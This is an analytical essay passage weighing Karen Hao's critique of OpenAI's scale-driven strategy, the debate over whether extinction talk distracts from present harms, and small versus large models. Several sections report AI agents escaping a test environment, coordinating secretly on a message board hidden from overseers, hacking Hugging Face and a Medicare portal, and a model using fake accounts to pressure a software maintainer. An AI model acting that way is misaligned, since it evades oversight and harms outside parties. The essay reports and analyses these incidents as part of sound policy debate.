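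OpenAI's justification for building at scale has moved from preventing harm to spreading benefits, and both versions require it to build as much as it can. In 2015, the argument was that OpenAI had to be ahead so that Google would not be. In *Our principles*, Altman explains "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" by a belief in universal prosperity, which he says requires huge amounts of AI infrastructure. As The Decoder noted, he contrasts a few companies controlling superintelligence with AI in everyone's hands, and leaves out a world of many competing providers. OpenAI can remain the central supplier in the future he prefers. Keeping a conclusion after the reasons for it have changed can be a sign of self-deception. There can be two good reasons for the same policy, but if safety had been driving the decisions, it should at some point have led OpenAI to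 build less.

### The training halt of August 2026

For most of its history, OpenAI never paused AI training. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. Researchers took about a week to discover the attack, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

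A second problem arose with a different model, Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability. Its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development in that case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

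OpenAI described the halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives scores, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitored. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quoted Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

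Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run. It announced the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also confirmed the "Critical" rating and said it would release Astra soon. Some smaller experiments remained on hold.

Hao's critics can fairly cite the halt. It delayed research during an intense race, and Wallstreetcn noted that it could affect OpenAI's plans to go public. Altman said that no single event had caused it, but that several observations had shown models behaving in ways their developers did not intend, while their abilities grew faster than expected. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required. OpenAI would have had little reason to add them if it used safety only as a sales pitch.

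The danger was also real. OpenAI reported that in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. These tests were part of OpenAI's own evaluation, and an alarming result can also advertise a product. That doubt doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because another company suffered it. Hao's remark that fears of rogue AI lack scientific evidence is harder to defend after a summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked real companies. Loss of control has now happened on a small scale, though this does not show that AI will cause human extinction.

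There are also reasons to be cautious about what the halt shows. It followed a public accident that hurt other companies, at a time when doing nothing, like halting, would have hurt OpenAI. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although in its own post it listed the incident first among the developments that had made them urgent. Forlini noted that OpenAI had still not published a full technical account of the attack when it announced the safeguards, so outsiders could not judge whether they were adequate.

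OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. Its evidence included a test with decoy targets, in which an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but OpenAI wanted to restart training, and it had both designed the test and set the standard for passing it.

Sincere belief explains the halt better than pure cynicism does, at least for the people who argued for it. The halt is weaker evidence against self-deception, because it was short and OpenAI ended it with a plan to build further. The company expects its models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". If so, each dangerous model becomes a reason to build a more capable one to guard against it, much as Google's lead was once a reason to start OpenAI.

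Pachocki, however, told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordinating this kind of slowdown "across labs and across countries". In 2015 Altman proposed OpenAI on the assumption that nobody could stop AI. If rival laboratories can agree to wait for one another, that assumption was too strong, and the fear that someone worse will build it first is a much weaker justification for building at scale.

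## Does worry about AI catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Many of OpenAI's critics would object to how much people talk about AI catastrophe even if the company's leaders were entirely sincere about the danger. Senators, reporters and donors have limited time and money, and any they spend on human extinction is unavailable for the labelers in Nairobi or the aquifer under Cerrillos. A warning that a product might end the world can also help the company, because it suggests to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

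The claim that worry about AI catastrophe draws attention from present harms is known as the distraction argument. It spread in 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* replied that June with an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors thought such talk fueled a race between nations, weakened calls for regulation and let a narrow group of technologists dominate the discussion.

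### How the critics differ

Hao's main example is Altman's first appearance before the US Senate, in May 2023. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she says that when senators asked about jobs, copyright and the environment, Altman steered them toward rogue AI systems escaping from data centers. She says "all the senators shifted" after that to thinking about future regulation.

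The line Hao gives Altman is her own paraphrase. At the hearing he did propose licenses for the most capable models and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. But he also called language models' power to manipulate people one of his greatest concerns, and said GPT-4 would eliminate some jobs. Hao is right that his concrete proposals were mostly about future models, but she is wrong about the senators. That September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a plan that combined licensing with legal liability, disclosure about training data and protection for children, though Congress never passed it.

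Her complaint goes beyond distraction. She told Hendrix that each company claims only it can bring people to heaven, and that otherwise everyone risks going to hell. In Scientific American she asked how long people should put up with actual harms for the "speculative possibility" that everything turns out fine, so in her account both the promise of utopia and the threat of doom distract people. She also said she does not believe AI will develop agency. But her argument about resources doesn't depend on that belief, because a company could use a true prophecy to gather land and power as easily as a false one.

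Emily Bender, who helped write *Stochastic Parrots*, and the sociologist Alex Hanna rely much more on the prophecy being false. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they treat predictions of doom and of abundance as advertisements for the same imaginary power. In 2023, they had complained in Scientific American that "AI doomers" cited "junk science", including claims about GPT-4 that nobody could check because OpenAI would not describe its training data.

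"The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, attributes these beliefs to seven movements that make up the acronym, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres traced the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the same ideas lead people both to build AGI and to fear it. Their argument may help explain why some donors have funded both AGI development and work on its dangers, but it doesn't show whether a particular warning is correct.

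*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces a moral objection from Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. She says AI already threatens or shapes the lives of low-wage workers, disabled people and others. She argues that waiting for a danger that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the danger to these people doesn't matter until then. No survey could refute this, though a safety researcher would answer that extinction would kill them too.

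### What happens to public concern

If the distraction argument holds for ordinary readers, people who have just read about extinction should care less about AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain.

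Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic AI. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

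The table compares people who read headlines about catastrophe with people who read nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
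|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
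| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second study fits the distraction argument, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Going by the published figures, the third study is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

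This is good evidence against the simplest form of the argument. It is weaker evidence about politics, because participants rated each danger separately and could call all of them serious, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The experiments also measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, and three years of such headlines might have a different effect. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

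Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, responded to the results by admitting he had been wrong to think that worry about catastrophe distracts from present harms. He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, after watching people with the two concerns benefit from each other's work in Washington.

Campaigners against catastrophic risk seem to need to talk about present harms to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public communication about AI, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilization. They found that public concern rose when messages were about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health.

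Public interest in AI catastrophe also rises and falls. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and children's birthday parties. Researchers could have used that shift to check whether coverage of data work or water grew as coverage of extinction shrank. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, still lists the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators as open questions.

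### Laws, grants and company priorities

Swoboda and colleagues looked for effects beyond individual opinion and found little support for the distraction argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, but readers can check most of their evidence.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Bender has complained that the Senate gave one of its nine AI Insight Forums in 2023 entirely to doomsday scenarios. The other eight covered subjects including workers, elections, privacy and copyright.

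The critics' best evidence is the international summit Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution. But the treatment of Kenyan data workers who serve American companies is also an international problem, and the summit did not focus on it.

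Funding for critics of present harms also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded and where Hanna works, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, raising its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. But foundations plan grants well in advance, and nobody knows what the institute would have received if fewer people had worried about extinction.

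Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the growth to ChatGPT, which also made more people worry about catastrophe. ChatGPT does seem to explain most of the investment, although fear of losing to Google helped OpenAI attract its first donors and staff.

OpenAI's behavior is hard to reconcile with a plan to distract lawmakers with talk of extinction. The company opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group whose first target, chosen in late 2025, was the sponsor of a similar bill in New York. Hao could fairly reply that OpenAI welcomed regulation of future dangers only while nobody was proposing any. By May 2025, she notes, Altman was asking the Senate for a "light-touch approach" so that the United States could beat China. Work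 on future risks and care for present workers both fared poorly at OpenAI when they got in the way of growth, with the superalignment team struggling to get chips and Okinyi's team struggling to get counseling.

### Shared remedies and conflicting ones

Safety researchers often answer that the same laws would help with both problems. Companies that have to pay for the damage their systems cause have a reason to prevent both small and large accidents. California's September 2025 law on the most powerful models requires big developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Present harms may also make catastrophes worse, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. For instance, a country where nobody trusts the news would cope badly with a pandemic.

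Their other reply is that a warning can be true even if someone profits from it, as smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price answered Nature's editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average.

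Critics distrust calculations like this because the probability is a guess. Bender has mocked the figure of 10⁵⁸ future lives in writing on existential risk. With a number that large, even a tiny probability outweighs the needs of everyone alive. This is a strong objection to basing policy on tiny, invented probabilities, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the danger is substantial and close.

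The critics have a stronger case when they say that present harms and catastrophic risks need different remedies. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data might do nothing to stop a system that escapes human control. Laws written for the largest models can also fail to cover the small ones that screen job applicants or flag pedestrians in Johannesburg. Newsom gave a similar argument as one reason for his veto.

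The conflict may be sharpest over security. Someone who fears that thieves will steal a dangerous model wants laboratories to lock up their methods and vet their staff, while a data worker who wants to know which company she is working for needs them to be more open. A government could in principle require both, since a list of contractors wouldn't help anyone build a superintelligence. But a legislature that has time for only one AI bill a year has to decide which comes first, and the Zurich experiments can't show which it will choose.

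### The agent incidents and Christiano's warning

In June 2026, Hao told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that Altman had asked Congress to regulate "a totally fictitious problem", by which she meant models that go rogue or get out of their data centers (*Exposing the 'brute force' of AI*). OpenAI's models did go rogue the next month, in the attack on Hugging Face, though they did not move themselves to another data center.

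That same July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, and when the project's volunteer maintainer resisted, it created fake accounts to pressure them. The institute says no harm resulted. In October, it reported in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" that when it replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

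*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano used this case in Toronto in November. He began the Hinton Lectures, a series named for Geoffrey Hinton, by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He had helped invent the technique of training models on human rankings while at OpenAI, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

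The OpenAI board member used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one citizen against the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. A week later he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

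These numbers are one expert's judgment, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen and that few people shared his view of what to do. To support his estimates, he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and what he saw as perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

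Christiano's advice does not suit OpenAI, because he wants the laboratories to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, which he expects to take months and perhaps a year. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that used doom as advertising would be unlikely to want a member of its foundation's board to say this. Hao might still recognize the familiar appeal to a rival in Christiano's reasoning, since he argues in part that an adversary could steal the methods and race ahead while careful laboratories slowed down.

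Writers who hold the distraction argument kept making it after the summer's incidents. Lennard (2026) restated it in September in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are expected to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the industry had imposed.

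The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was less dismissive. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thought the prediction absurd and said such talk had made things worse, but he was glad Coxon had shown the public what people inside the laboratories believe.

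The incidents weaken the contrast between real harms and speculative ones. An OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal was both a privacy violation of the kind that critics of present harms have long cared about and a small case of what safety researchers had predicted. A regulator who investigates such a breach is working on both problems, though the incidents don't make Christiano's forecast correct.

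### Allies and opponents

Both groups opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The California nonprofits wanted to protect charitable assets, and the signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter feared what an unrestrained company would do with AGI. Safety groups and civil rights groups also campaigned against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to combine worries about AI catastrophe with worries about present harms. On 29 April 2026 he held a panel at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The speakers included Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger and two experts from China. Sanders said that the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway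 train with no brakes". Responsible Statecraft reported that one of the Chinese guests, Xue Lan, worried about rapid job losses as well as existential risk.

Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized Sanders for inviting scientists from China. Sanders is closer to Hao here than he might seem, because he was rejecting the idea that America must beat an evil rival. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that Tegmark was delighted by the range of people now worried about AI, and joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Sanders and Steve Bannon, a nationalist and former Trump adviser.

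Bender and Hanna were appalled by the panel. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026), they went through a recording of it with Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. Maréchal called an AI takeover "made up" and said progressives were falling for the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. She also distrusted the money that effective altruists were putting into elections, fellowships and think tanks. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned labor and data centers only in asides. The distraction argument was accurate at least about how he used his time that evening.

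Their factual claims have held up less well. Krueger said on the panel that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, and Hanna called this "bullshit". By the end of the year, AI was writing most of the companies' code. Bender described agents as text generators connected to other software, producing "random actions", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together for months.

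But the incidents support another point Bender and Hanna made. Hanna said that Krueger was "displacing accountability" by talking about what autonomous systems would do rather than who connects them to critical systems. Maréchal observed that people who discuss nuclear weapons never treat the bomb as the decision-maker. Somebody at the UK institute turned on the internet access, and somebody at OpenAI left agents running without noticing that they had a message board. Safety researchers can accept all of this and still worry about what a more capable system would do with the same access.

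Hao has put her hopes in a different coalition. In *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026), she says that protests stalled more than $100 billion worth of American data centers in 2025, and that they bring together environmental groups, working-class residents and people who can't stand the noise. People who fear an AI takeover also have reason to welcome the delay, because a laboratory can't train a larger model without somewhere to put the chips. Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, which would suit both groups for a while. They would disagree once somebody proposed terms for lifting it, because clean power, recycled water and union wages might satisfy the neighbors but would do nothing to reassure Christiano.

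## Could useful AI have been built without this scale?

A moratorium on new data centers would do society little harm if companies could make useful AI without them. Hao thinks they could. The empire thesis relies on this claim most in its objections to the use of power, water and land, because those demands grow with the amount of computing. The claim matters less to its objections about labor, since OpenAI could have afforded to treat the labelers in Nairobi better at any scale.

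裴 reports that Hao compares Silicon Valley's models to rockets and wants more "bicycles", meaning small systems made for particular jobs. A small system may be enough for a radio station that only needs to transcribe its archive, but OpenAI wants a single system that can do most kinds of work. That goal might require enormous computers, but even then nobody would have to build them all within a few years.

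### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Hao's fullest example of a bicycle comes from Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster in her 2022 series. Five tribes in the far north of New Zealand collectively own the station, according to RNZ's *Media Releases*. In 2016 the station wanted to transcribe interviews with native speakers in their nineties so learners could read along. Few people knew te reo Māori, the Māori language, well enough to do this by hand, and a program could learn to do it only from speech that somebody had already transcribed.

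Te Hiku solved the problem by first writing sentences that covered the sounds of the language, then asking people to read them aloud, which beginners could do too. It promised $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had recorded some 200,000 phrases, or 310 hours of speech, according to Hao's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (Pulitzer Center, 2022).

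The speakers still own their recordings, and Te Hiku acts as guardian. Its license is open only to organizations that respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. When Hao wrote, no other organization had used the license, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it.

The first model was 86 percent accurate. Te Hiku later trained a new 120-million-parameter model from scratch for both Māori and New Zealand English. It is about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and a thirteenth the size of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that Te Hiku's error rate, roughly the share of words the program gets wrong, fell from 27 to 10 percent. In *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article for the chipmaker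 Nvidia, Lee gives an accuracy of 92 percent for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes the two languages.

Te Hiku made its test from its own archive, which also supplied training data. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favors the dialect of the far north. As the model got better at understanding elders, it got worse on FLEURS, a standard international test. Te Hiku worried very little about this because FLEURS seems to have only four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly.

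A small model, built without relying on a giant one, was evidently enough for this job. Te Hiku built its first version on free Mozilla software that followed a method published by Baidu, and trained later versions on eight Nvidia chips. The work did need public money. RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019) reported that the government had awarded Te Hiku and a partner NZ$13 million over seven years, and Waatea News' *Te reo Māori boosted by AI?* (2025) reported another million dollars for a pronunciation coach.

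That first grant was worth about US$8 million. Giving the same amount to each of the world's 7,000 or so languages would cost $56 billion, which is less than a year and a half of Anthropic's current spending on computing. But Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organizes a network of Indigenous AI researchers, told Hao that most communities are too small to repeat what Te Hiku did. The Makah language of the Pacific Northwest, for example, has only around a dozen speakers.

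OpenAI had taken the opposite approach with Whisper, which it trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that these included 1,381 hours of Māori. That is more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in their ten days. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) called it "ground-breaking" that one model could transcribe many languages. They also asked who had given OpenAI the right to build on Indigenous data and release the result, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces in a post of the same title.

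Their complaint is about consent, which is separate from size, because a large company could accept Te Hiku's terms and a small one could copy recordings without asking. Te Hiku is stronger evidence that people can gather data fairly than that AI in general can stay small.

### AlphaFold and other specialized systems

AlphaFold is a more impressive example of useful small-scale AI. DeepMind's program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists could spend years working out the shape of a single protein. The 2020 version had about 93 million parameters, and DeepMind trained it in roughly eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own chips. The company later published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast is even smaller,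 with 37 million parameters, and in a 2023 comparison it beat the leading European forecasting system on 90 percent of measures.

Neither program needed a large language model, though AlphaFold borrowed ideas from Google's research on language. Both needed other expensive resources. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century and placed in a public archive. The archive's managers have estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000, so the training data would cost about $17 billion to replace. Google had also covered DeepMind's losses, which came to £477 million in 2019 alone.

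Small models can do remarkable things when somebody has already paid for clean data and there is a right answer to check against. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction meet both conditions. Most office work doesn't, because there is no archive of correct solutions to the new problems a company will face.

Still, Hao is right that useful tools often don't require scale, and much of what she wants from AI can be built without it. She mentions researchers in Africa, India and Latin America who use specialized models to steady power grids, raise farm yields and improve medical care. Scaled language models are a poor substitute for many of these specialized models.

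### DeepSeek and the price of a general model

Weeks after Hao finished her book, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests. In the profile of Hao, 裴 contrasts R1's training cost of $294,000 with more than $100 million for GPT-4, and presents this as a blow to Silicon Valley's belief that ability depends on scale. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value.

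The $294,000 covered only the last stage of training, in which DeepSeek improved the reasoning of an existing model, V3. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's main training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Including that run, GPT-4 cost about 17 times as much, not 340 times. Even $5.6 million is a poor measure of the resources DeepSeek needed, since the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its parent had spent over $500 million on chips. Te Hiku's grant was larger than the cost of V3's training run, but the radio station did not have more computing power than DeepSeek.

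V3 isn't small either. It has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that makes:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's model took about ten times the computing used for GPT-3. It showed that better methods and two more years of experience can make a large model much cheaper, but not that large models are unnecessary. DeepSeek also benefited from GPT-4 having already shown that the approach worked.

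Another alternative IBM describes is BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers built from documented sources under Hugging Face's guidance. BLOOM is a good answer to OpenAI's secrecy, but it is slightly larger than GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters | Chips used in training | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 93 million | 128 cores of Google's chips | Predicts protein shapes |
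| Te Hiku's bilingual model | 120 million | 8 | Transcribes Māori and New Zealand English |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 384 | Writes text in 46 languages |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | Answers questions, writes text and code |

The small models in the table do one job each, and the models that do many jobs are more than a thousand times larger. Research from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI, could give Hao better support. Its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the most advanced models. General ability can evidently fit in a fairly small model once someone knows how to build it. But developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, as DeepSeek did when it used 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to make smaller versions. A small model made this way saves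 electricity each time someone uses it, but making it still requires training a large one first.

### What large general models had done by late 2026

Hao told IBM that the industry's method had become "more alchemical than scientific", with companies adding data and computing power and hoping "something emerges". AI models have gained many new capabilities since then.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use these points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an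 AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

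Williams recounts that the proof came at the end of six months of such results. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had for the first time resolved a fairly famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow and is one of seven Millennium problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

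General models have also become useful for ordinary work. The best of them, working as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

These results refute the claim that scaling brings little benefit, at least in mathematics and programming. They also weaken Hao's statement that AGI isn't "scientifically grounded". The term is still vague, but believers in scaling predicted that larger general networks would become capable across many difficult fields, and that prediction could have failed. Dessewffy noted that optimists in Hao's book tend to look naïve or manipulative, and that she never assesses at length whether AGI is technically plausible. That omission is harder to defend now than when the evidence consisted of chatbots that wrote passable essays.

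That doesn't mean AGI has arrived. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch tested six recent models on its own staff's tasks. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", its November report, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answer.

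Computing power was also not the only requirement. Alpöge's proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that people have written and checked by hand over many years, much as AlphaFold relied on biologists' public archive. But no small or specialized system has produced anything like these results, so the best current evidence is that general ability did need scale.

### Falling prices and rising totals

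The case for going more slowly begins with how quickly AI becomes cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question for a model to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, another model reached that score for 0.04 cents per question.

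Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a buyer who waits a year saves 92 percent. The first buyers pay the most, since the cost falls 75-fold a year when a score is first reached but only about fivefold a year after two years.

These are prices for test scores, and they may make the technology look better than it is. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall came from investors subsidizing users. Another pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, which probably don't get cheaper as fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that prices fell by a factor of 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the test and level of ability. It also warns that much of the progress on benchmarks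 came only from using more expensive models.

A falling cost per answer doesn't reduce total spending if people buy enough additional answers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If the price of a given quality of work falls 13-fold while spending rises fourfold, a company can buy 52 times as much of that work. In practice, companies use much of that capacity for harder tasks and larger models. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed something similar in 1865, when more efficient steam engines made coal worth burning in more places and Britain burned more of it.

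The same reasoning applies to electricity. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists an Epoch finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even if chips did 40 percent more work per unit of electricity each year, running all that capacity would take more than twice as much power as the year before. Demand on grids and wells can therefore grow even while each question uses almost no electricity or water.

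Hao's critics could say that waiting works only if somebody else goes first, because a company can copy last year's best model cheaply only after a rival has paid to develop it. That explains some of the savings, but chips and training methods would also have improved in a slower race. Nobody knows how much of the 13-fold fall would still have happened.

The Riemann hypothesis may provide a partial test. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft proof without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. If it holds, a person could reach the most famous result of the AI boom at about the same time without a data center. But it would be little evidence that people could have matched the 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October, which no group of mathematicians was about to produce.

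### Who gained, and what research lost

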